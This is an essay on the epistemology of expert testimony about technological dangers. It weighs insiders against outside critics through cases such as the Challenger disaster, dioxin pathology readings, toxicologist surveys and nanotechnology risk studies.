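# Insiders or outside critics: whose word to trust about a technology's dangers

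## What counts as an insider, an outside critic and a claim of danger

Deciding whom to believe about a technology's dangers is part of the old problem of how people without expertise should treat the word of experts. Philosophers have worked on it since Plato, whose Socrates wonders in the *Charmides* whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Dangerous technologies complicate the problem because the people who know a product best are mostly those who make it, sell it or study it for a living, and they stand to lose money, work or reputation if the public comes to fear it. People without that stake often have no first-hand knowledge of how the technology is made or run.

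Cornelia Dean, a former science editor of the *New York Times*, was a young newspaper editor in 1979 when she worked on coverage of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In her book *Making Sense of Science*, she writes that the experts whom journalists asked about the safety of nuclear power had advanced degrees in nuclear engineering and experience running nuclear plants. But they also made their living from nuclear power, and casting doubt on any part of it could have put them out of business. Dean does not think they lied. She also warns against dismissing what people say just because they have a financial stake in it, since almost anyone could be dismissed this way. For example, people who deny climate change dismiss climate scientists because government grants fund their research.

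### Who is inside and who is outside

An *insider* is someone who works in, or is paid by, the field or industry whose product is in question. This includes people who left recently, such as the researchers who resigned from AI companies in 2026, and academics with industry funding, such as a university toxicologist whose laboratory gets its money from a chemical company. An *outside critic* assesses the danger without working in the industry or taking its money, and may well conclude that there is no danger. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests or audits a product and is part of neither the maker nor the groups campaigning against the product. It falls between insider and outside critic, and is closer to an insider if the maker pays for the audit.

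Insiders differ from one another, and so do outside critics. The engineer who ran the tests and the executive who speaks to the press know different things. A rival scientist, a regulator, a journalist and a campaigner have little in common except that the firm does not pay them. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) offer a way to sort such people by what they can do. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field intelligently with the people who work in it.

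Harry Collins spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he told Reisz (2007), in *Expert opinions*, "I can talk it, but I can't do it." When a gravitational-wave physicist questions him in a blind test, his answers often pass for a colleague's. Other scientists, even astrophysicists from the laboratory next door, tend to do badly on the same test. So a reporter who has spent ten years around reactor engineers may follow a safety argument better than an eminent physicist from a neighbouring field.

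Insiders' expertise varies in the same way. One physicist complained to Collins that the manager of a large project still did not really understand the detection method after two years. Collins and Evans credit good managers with "referred expertise", meaning that they have contributed to a related science and know what such work takes, though they could not do the project's technical work themselves. A chief executive who calls a product safe is often, at best, repeating what others reported.

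People without formal qualifications can also have useful knowledge. After fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers. The farmers had long kept sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant and knew how the animals and the rainwater behaved on that land. Collins and Evans, who take the case from the sociologist Brian Wynne, think the farmers knew more than the scientists in some respects, and that the scientists should have added this knowledge to their own. Reisz describes AIDS activists who had more success. When doctors planned placebo trials of the drug AZT in 1985, Act Up objected that dying patients on placebo would look for other treatments and spoil the data. The activists learned enough microbiology and statistics that the researchers brought them in,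 and the science improved.

How sure someone sounds is a poor guide to whether they are an insider. Collins and Evans argue that scientists directly involved in a dispute are slow to become certain, because colleagues keep confronting them with counter-arguments. The most certain tend to be scientists one step further out, who hear a condensed account of the dispute.

### Warnings, reassurances and ways of being wrong

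A *warning* is a statement that a danger is real or larger than people believe. A *reassurance* is a statement that a danger is absent, small or under control. A speaker has a *conflict of interest* when their money, career or standing depends on what others come to believe. Warnings and reassurances need separate treatment because such a conflict usually favors one over the other. A reactor engineer who calls the reactor safe is saying what the employer wants customers to hear. If the same engineer calls it unsafe, that is a *statement against interest*, one that harms the speaker's own interests if people believe it. For a campaigner whose group raises money on the danger, a reassurance is the statement against interest. Some businesses also gain from alarm. Dean notes that much of the evidence for an epidemic of bedbugs in New York came from companies that hire out bedbug-sniffing dogs.

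A speaker can fail a listener in three ways: by not knowing about the danger, by knowing and not saying so, or by sincerely believing what suits them. The third is the hardest to catch because there is no lie to expose or memo to leak. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out that interests can distort even an honest expert's opinion. He worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because the colleagues who might have corrected it are biased too. Training does not seem to protect experts much. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, reads the empirical evidence as showing that they are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

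Dean describes something similar in prostate cancer care, where the surgeon recommends surgery and the radiologist recommends radiation. Both may be sincere. Part of the explanation may be that doctors who doubt the value of surgery don't often become surgeons. This would be a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because people with certain beliefs are more likely to enter, stay in or speak for a group.

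### Choosing between experts without being one

Goldman discusses the *novice–expert problem*, which is how someone without expertise can decide which of several disagreeing experts to believe. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had held that a layperson's trust in experts must be blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic and listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of competence, interests and biases, and track records. Levy (2024) goes through the same list in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and concludes that novices lack the expertise needed to use it well.

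A novice cannot check most of an expert's premises, but can watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other doesn't answer the rebuttals, Goldman counts that as some sign that the first knows more. He admits that a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are. Levy is more skeptical. He expects prepared debaters to look better than genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating.

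Agreement among experts looks more reliable, and Levy grants that it is evidence. But it counts only to the extent that the experts reached their views with some independence, which is hard to judge from outside. Scientists constantly rely, for good reasons, on co-authors' measurements and on theories from fields they have never worked in. When climate contrarians call the consensus groupthink, a novice would need to know the field to tell healthy deference from herding.

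Credentials are appraisals by other experts, so anyone relying on them must still decide whether those experts deserve trust. They weed out people with no training, but in lasting disputes both sides usually have them. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the people casting doubt on climate science.

Goldman's rule about interests is that if one expert has a clear bias, the rival has none, and a novice has nothing else to go on, the novice should lean towards the rival. Levy replies that each side accuses the other of bias, and that climate scientists do depend on grants and care about prestige. He may be giving up on the rule too early. As Goldman says, who pays whom is often among the easier things for an outsider to find out, and a salary from the manufacturer is a more direct stake than a research grant. But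 an outsider can't tell from the payment how much it influenced the expert's opinion.

Goldman puts most hope in track records. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Claims of danger are hard to test this way. If a warning leads to precautions and nothing happens, the precautions may have worked or the warning may have been wrong, and for some catastrophes there is no record at all. Even with plenty of data, people can disagree about whether a prediction was right. Levy cites the 2008 recession, which one estimate links to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

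Levy complains more broadly that people use these tests only to extend the trust they already have in familiar sources to new ones. He has a good point about long-running disputes, because where an easy test exists, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. But he concedes that the tests filter out some bad testimony, and a listener who cannot settle a dispute may still have grounds to lean one way.

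### What "safe" leaves open

Experts can also disagree about a danger without disagreeing about the evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) observed that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and it has to be stronger when a mistake would be worse. A scientist needs more confidence to say that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to say that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

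People can make two kinds of error about dangers. A *false alarm* is a warning about a danger that turned out not to exist, and a *missed danger* is a real one that people denied, overlooked or failed to act on. Calling something "safe" combines a probability with a choice about which error is worse, so two honest experts can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to call it safe.

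Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows that this affects even how scientists read laboratory slides. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Other pathologists later re-read the slides of the female rats' livers, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree and decided by majority vote.

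Borderline growths were hard to classify. Pathologists will miss some cancers if they call every doubtful growth harmless, and report cancers that are not there if they call every one malignant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve this, because most of the borderline cases were in livers from the two higher doses, which showed visible poisoning. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its regulation. The source of funding may have influenced that reading, but the standard categories for rat liver growths had also changed in the 1980s. It is very hard for an outsider to tell whether the reading reflected a better classification scheme, a different view of which error is worse, or a sincere bias.

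Reassurances based on studies like this can also be wrong. With 50 female rats at each dose, an increase in cancer of one rat in a hundred would not show up, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose does not establish that there was none. Whether to assume a safe threshold anyway is partly a judgement about which errors to risk. Douglas reports that countries that assume one have set acceptable dioxin levels about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States that do not.

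Scientists could report probabilities and leave others to decide what counts as "safe". Rudner objected that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is. His objection seems too quick, since a scientist can report a range and say how uncertain it is. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, on practical grounds, for scientists who advise policy makers. MacGillivray (2019) would move value judgements from risk assessment into a structured analysis of the decision. Until experts routinely do that, a listener who hears "safe" has to ask how likely the harm is, and how likely it would have to be before the speaker stopped using the word.

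Disputes over facts can be hard to separate from differences of aim, as the advice on COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15 shows. The UK's vaccination committee advised against vaccination, citing considerable uncertainty about safety. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it because the benefits, in its view, outweighed the risks. The UK government then authorised it too, counting disrupted schooling and mental health among the risks of refusing. The bioethicist Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, treats the split between the British and American bodies as a dispute over facts, on which laypeople should suspend judgement, and the split between the British committee and its government as a difference of aims. This division is probably too simple, since two committees looking at the same thin evidence could give different advice if one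 feared an unnoticed side effect more.

### How far a statement should move a listener

The *likelihood ratio* of a statement is how many times more probable the statement is if the danger is real than if it is not. With S for the statement and D for the danger being real:

LR = P(S | D) / P(S | not D)

The ratio's numerator is the probability that this speaker would say S if the danger were real, and its denominator is the probability that they would say S if it were not. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the danger is real after hearing S equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 should raise the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

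Knowledge alone does not move the ratio away from 1. If a spokesperson would call the product safe whatever the tests showed, their reassurance has a ratio near 1. So does a campaigner's warning if they would issue the same one about any new chemical. A warning that could get an engineer fired usually has a higher ratio, because few people would risk their job over a danger they did not believe in. The engineer may still be mistaken.

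Goldman uses the ratio to show when a second person's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose X issues a warning and Y agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A disciple who repeats everything a guru says fails this test, and so does a follower who agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X is right. A hundred employees citing one internal safety report may therefore add little to it, as may a hundred campaigners citing one alarming paper. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y would notice some of X's errors, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment or looked for flaws in X's reasoning.

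## The case for trusting insiders

People who build and run a technology have unpublished test results, see its failures first, and have skills that no manual contains. Outside critics mostly rely on what insiders release. Some companies have used that position to hide harm, but they could do so only because they knew about it. Defenders of insiders therefore argue that anyone who dismisses insiders because of who pays them loses the best information available and ends up relying on critics who may not understand the technology.

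### What insiders see first

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, draws on interviews with engineers to describe problems with the shuttle's main engines, hardly any of which would have been visible to someone who only watched the launches. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, and many of the fuel pumps' turbine blades had cracked.

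Some of what insiders know is hard for them to put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in intensive care for newborns. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and listed the cues they relied on. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

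These nurses might have done badly in the kind of debate that Goldman suggests novices watch. A well-read critic could have cited the literature against them, even though it was incomplete.

### Critics outside their field

An outside critic may be what the philosopher Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

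Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who judges questions in another field without both has a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is fair for astrology, but it usually takes a lot of knowledge to recognise when it is true of a field. They might also say that their own evidence settles the matter, but if it did, it would be odd for the dispute to continue.

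Ballantyne expects trespassers' most common defense to be that their skills carry over. Psychologists have studied when skills do. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it again. But the two tasks were nearly identical, and skills often don't carry over when tasks differ more. Brazilian children who did arithmetic easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Experimenters told middle-school pupils that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three quarters of them gave a number.

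People who lack competence in a field tend not to notice, so a trespasser's confidence is no evidence that their skills transfer to the new field. Ballantyne compares trespassers to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it. The sensible response is to ask the pianist to play some jazz, but an outside critic of a technology often has no record in that field to show.

Not everyone accepts the rule against epistemic trespassing. Noahpinion's blog essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* disputes who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This matters for dangerous technologies because an industry that can define its own field can call any critic a trespasser. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that trespassers must also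 know how and to whom to defer.

Ballantyne's own account raises a bigger difficulty for defenders of insiders. He points out that many questions are *hybridized*, meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from several fields. Most questions about danger are like this. Whether a reactor threatens the town next to it depends on the reactor, but also on what radiation does to the body, where the wind blows and how people behave in an evacuation. A reactor engineer who confidently answers the whole question is trespassing too. Ballantyne advises experts to stick to the narrower questions they are competent to answer, or to work with people from the other fields and "never trespass alone". His argument supports trusting insiders about the reactor, but gives no reason to trust them more than others about the evacuation.

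### Doubt close to the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people came to believe that nuclear missiles would hit their targets. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how doubt varied with their distance from the work. People who produce the knowledge know its weak points and are often unsure of it. People who rely on the results without producing them, such as officials committed to a missile programme, are surer. Doubt rises again among people who are hostile to the programme or prefer a rival technology. The trough is the dip in uncertainty between these two doubtful groups. If insiders simply said whatever helped their industry, the people closest to the product ought to sound as confident as the committed officials.

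This fits what Collins and Evans say about scientific disputes, where certainty is highest one step away from the research. MacKenzie adds a group of doubters further away. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, wanted more spending on bombers and attacked the accuracy of missiles in his campaign. A course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie on other causes such doubts served, including a more dovish defence policy and larger warheads.

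The far end of the curve seems to mix distance from the technology with hostility to it. Goldwater, a senator and Air Force reservist, was not especially remote from the subject. The trough also describes how sure people are, not whether they are right. It is still some help to a listener, because doubt from someone who takes the measurements is more informative than doubt from someone with a rival weapon to promote, and a programme manager's confidence may reflect little more than not having seen the measurements up close.

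A survey on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, found insiders more worried than the public about some harms. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked identically worded questions of 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers by mail and 1,015 American adults by telephone. The scientists came from a list of roughly 1,000 of the most cited in the field. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*, more than 30 per cent of the scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20 per cent of the public. For pollution, the figures were 20 per cent of the scientists and 15 per cent of the public, a small gap for samples of this size.

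The scientists worried more than the public about what the materials might do to bodies and the environment, but less about what the technology might do to society. The survey's other five risks, all of which worried the public more, included lost privacy, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. Even on health, most scientists did not express concern. Dietram Scheufele, the lead author, summed up their position as "we don't know. The research hasn't been done."

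An insider who warns of a technology's dangers and calls for more research is speaking partly against their own interest, since public fear could reduce the field's funding. But calling for more research also means asking for grants, so the insider risks less than it seems.

The result was also unusual, because scientists had mostly seen less risk than the public did in nuclear power and genetically modified food. Earlier in 2007, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues) had found the same pattern for nanotechnology in Switzerland, though with only 46 experts, not chosen at random. Insiders can evidently worry more than outsiders, but there is no general rule that they do.

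### Which insiders were right about the shuttle

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA's management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39 per cent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been slightly less than one in a million. NASA changed the shuttle after each accident, so the risk may have varied between flights, but no reasonable allowance for that makes the managers' figure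 plausible.

Before *Challenger*, though, no one could have told from the flight record who was right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and a nearly 100 per cent chance if it was 1 in 100,000. The clean record therefore very slightly favored the managers. Only insiders could see the evidence against them, which was in the hardware.

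Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them or blown past them. When one ring came back eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three", because in a test a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Feynman thought this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

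The engineers did not agree with one another either. Feynman collected separate estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. The last column of the table shows the probability, under each estimate, of 135 flights without such a failure.

| Who made the estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of 135 flights without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
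| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engines' maker | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Feynman, counting only unknown problems | at least 1 in 500 | at most 76% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The engineers who built the shuttle's main engines thought them about 30 times safer than the Marshall engineers did. That doesn't fit the certainty trough, according to which the makers should have been among the least sure. They may have known the engines better, or they may have been influenced by having a product to sell. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but this does little to show who was right, since all but the most pessimistic estimates made such a record likely and engineers kept improving the engines. The consultant's estimate of the risk does look too high, so the insiders probably did better here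 than the person brought in from outside.

One of the better forecasts for the boosters needed little inside knowledge. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked up nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. After allowing for the early failures of new designs, Feynman put the rate for mature rockets at perhaps 1 in 50. He thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. On a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

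The public did not hear the engineers' figures because the engineers reported to managers, who spoke for NASA. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, or that they may have sincerely believed their number, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

During the Apollo programme, NASA's planners calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon, and the agency's head did not want such figures made public. Apollo lost nobody in space, so either the insiders' estimate was much too pessimistic or it frightened people into taking enough care.

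Warnings about the boosters also failed to reach senior officials. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather because they feared the O-rings would not seal. Their own managers overruled them, and the officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the objection. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". A member of the public who decided in 1985 to trust the insiders would in practice have been trusting NASA's management. The engineers' numbers came out only after the accident, when an outsider had the authority to question engineers directly.

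### Rare failures and lucky escapes

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his showing how well it serves people such as fire commanders. They agreed that intuition is skilled only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses caring for sick babies met both conditions, because they saw many cases and soon found out which babies had infections. Long-term political forecasters meet neither, and in one large study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

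Rare disasters give insiders almost nothing to learn from. Nobody at NASA in 1985 had seen a shuttle lost. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its supports. Years of experience with ordinary fires would not have taught them the signs of collapse. They would not necessarily have felt less confident, since people cannot reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their faulty ones.

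This is a serious objection to trusting insiders about catastrophes, but it applies to intuition, and engineers can also test parts until they break and count failures, as Ullian did. Feynman admired the team that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a demanding customer would and treated any error found late as very serious. Only about six such errors had turned up. Testing like this gives insiders frequent feedback without anybody dying. NASA's managers instead relied on intuition in conditions where Kahneman and Klein would not trust it, saying that crewed flight called for "engineering judgment" where uncrewed programmes used numerical probabilities.

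Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

When feedback misleads people who run dangerous machines, it is usually because of a lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to assess a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by chance, and in a third the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success.

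In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a likely storm that carried a 40 per cent chance of wrecking its wheels. Some were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

Driving on could be reasonable, since repeated survival is evidence that the rover might be tougher than the official figure suggests. But participants in both groups accepted the 40 per cent figure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that the earlier escapes made the same figure feel less dangerous. No real rover was at stake in these exercises, so the size of the effect may not carry over to actual launches.

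The direction of the effect matches what happened with the shuttle's engines. After blades in the fuel pumps cracked, NASA stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely, so by its definition no engine had failed. Feynman compared arguments from past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

Insiders are most exposed to this effect because they see the near misses. An outsider who never heard about the eroded O-rings could not be reassured by them. But near misses do not always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became more careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The same kind of O-ring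 damage alarmed the Thiokol engineers and reassured the officials who claimed a safety factor of three.

### How far an insider's word reaches

Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for people who are skilled at some of their professional tasks and not at others, which they think is normal for professionals. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals and the people watching them have trouble seeing where the skill stops.

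Insiders are most likely to have the necessary skill when they explain how a technology works, what has already gone wrong and what the tests found. A booster engineer who reports that a ring eroded to a third of its radius is sharing something an outsider could not have known, and the main worry is whether the company will let the engineer say it. Estimating the chance of losing a shuttle on the next flight also required inside knowledge of the rings, but it depended on a count of how often other rockets had failed too, and an outsider with access to the records could have made that count as well as Ullian did. For a kind of accident that has never happened, there may be no such count to make.

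Insiders have the least advantage in judging harm that spreads through a whole society. The nanotechnology scientists were less worried than the public about lost jobs and an arms race, but knowing how to make a nanoparticle gives a chemist no particular insight into labour markets or military strategy. Their concern about health deserves more weight, because they knew what the particles were and how little testing anyone had done. Even there, toxicologists would have to measure the harm, and many of them have never made a nanoparticle.

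## The case for trusting outside critics

Scientists who make nanoparticles and toxicologists who test them tend to disagree about how dangerous the particles are, even though they may work at the same university. People who trust outside critics more think such disagreements are predictable, even if nobody is lying. In their view, insiders have a financial reason to believe in the product, people who doubt it seldom join the industry or stay in it, and those who remain share assumptions that only an outsider would think to question.

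### Pay, recruitment and departure

Brian Martin had just finished a doctorate in theoretical physics when he joined the campaign against uranium mining in Australia in 1976. His best-known opponents were Sir Ernest Titterton, a professor of nuclear physics, and Sir Philip Baxter, a former head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission. Titterton said virtually all experts supported nuclear power. Martin (1996), in *Confronting the experts*, concedes that most nuclear experts did, but he thinks they had a vested interest because nuclear power suited their careers and worldview. He also doubts that knowing how neutrons scatter gave them any special authority on energy policy.

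Martin then looked up what the two men had written earlier. In the 1960s, when they hoped to keep open the option of Australian nuclear weapons, they admitted that civil nuclear power could help weapons spread. They denied it in the 1970s, when it had become a central argument against nuclear power. Martin opposed nuclear power and chose the quotations. International safeguards had also tightened by then, so an honest change of mind is possible. Still, a convenient reversal by the same people is more suspicious than a disagreement between two camps, because a difference in training can't explain it.

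Recruitment and departures can make an industry nearly unanimous even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of all young engineers think a technology is safe and half doubt it. If 20 per cent of the believers but only 5 per cent of the doubters take jobs in the industry, believers will make up 80 per cent of the recruits. If 5 per cent of the believers and 15 per cent of the doubters then leave each year, believers will be about 92 per cent of those who remain after ten years.

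A journalist who polled these engineers would find overwhelming confidence that the technology is safe, but the engineers would have had that confidence before they took the job. The poll would come out much the same whether or not the technology was dangerous, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that people make up their minds before they see the evidence. If working with the technology turns doubters into believers, their confidence is some evidence that it is safe.

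Martin adds that experts who dissent may be slandered, have publications blocked or lose their jobs, while those who conform get promotions and awards. A doubter who stays therefore has good reason to keep quiet.

### Experts who differ by employer

If these pressures matter, experts with similar training should judge dangers differently depending on where they work. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic tested this in a 1992 study of American toxicologists. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that among the 170 members of the Society of Toxicology who answered, those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* later repeated the comparison with 150 Canadian toxicologists, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) did so with 312 British ones. All three surveys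 asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, 1993 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, 1994 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Only about a third of the Canadian and British toxicologists returned the questionnaire, and the groups were so small that the British gap could be due to chance. But chance is less likely to produce a gap in the same direction in all three countries.

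The groups differed in more than their employers. In Britain, women made up 38 per cent of the university toxicologists and 23 per cent of those in industry, and women gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of 29 hazards. But the difference in the share of women cannot explain much of the British gap. To explain all of it, women would have to have been about 63 percentage points more likely than men to agree with the statement. Experience could explain more, since industry toxicologists did more product testing and academics did more research. Slovic and colleagues say that separating such causes would take further research.

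The British survey also gives some reason to think that recruitment matters. Academics were much more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, which might be expected if employers influence judgement. But academics were also much more likely to see that level of risk in alcohol and suntanning, which few chemical or drug companies have any reason to defend. Perhaps people who worry less about risks in general are more willing to work in industry.

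Experts are similarly divided over nuclear waste. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those working for universities or for state and local governments tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than those working as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. This pattern held regardless of field, though life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers. The differences were statistically significant, but even modest differences can reach significance in a sample this large.

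For nanotechnology, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Maria Powell's 2007 study compared scientists who develop nanomaterials with scientists who might later study their effects on health. Most of the developers saw no new or substantial risk, while most of the health scientists worried that there might be one. Mody (2008) reports in *The larger world of nano* that the developers, mostly physicists and chemists, were sure that the public's fears were irrational. Nearly all of them got their information on nanomaterials' toxicity from news outlets such as CNN, and only one had read peer-reviewed research on it.

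The anthropologist Mikael Johansson found much the same split when he interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists during two years of fieldwork in Swedish and American laboratories. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) reports that the nanoscientists played down the risks and spoke of their materials with affection, while the toxicologists emphasized how unpredictable the materials were. Both groups had the same standards of safe conduct in the laboratory. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a web survey in which nanoscientists and engineers likewise saw the least risk, and the people who assess and regulate nanomaterials saw the most.

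These results can be consistent with the survey by Scheufele and colleagues, in which nanotechnology scientists worried more than the public about health. That survey compared scientists with laypeople, most of whom had heard little about nanotechnology, and insiders can be more worried than the public but less worried than toxicologists.

Beliefs about risk also affect what people learn. Mody describes a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers that produced nanomaterials. Thirty-five said their materials posed no special risks. Organisations that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor their workplaces. A laboratory that assumes its materials are safe is therefore less likely to collect the measurements that could prove it wrong.

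### Assumptions that insiders share

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that scientists need background assumptions to tell which hypothesis an observation supports. One of her examples is the chipped stones left by early humans. Anthropologists who thought that hunting by men drove human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools. Others, who gave more weight to gathering by women, saw them as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

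Scientists cannot examine assumptions they haven't noticed, and colleagues who share those assumptions are unlikely to point them out. Longino concludes that objectivity is a property of scientific communities more than of individuals, and that a community is more objective when people with different assumptions criticise its work. She sets four conditions. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals. Its members must change their beliefs in response to criticism. They and their critics must share some standards for judging arguments. Intellectual authority must not depend on political or economic power.

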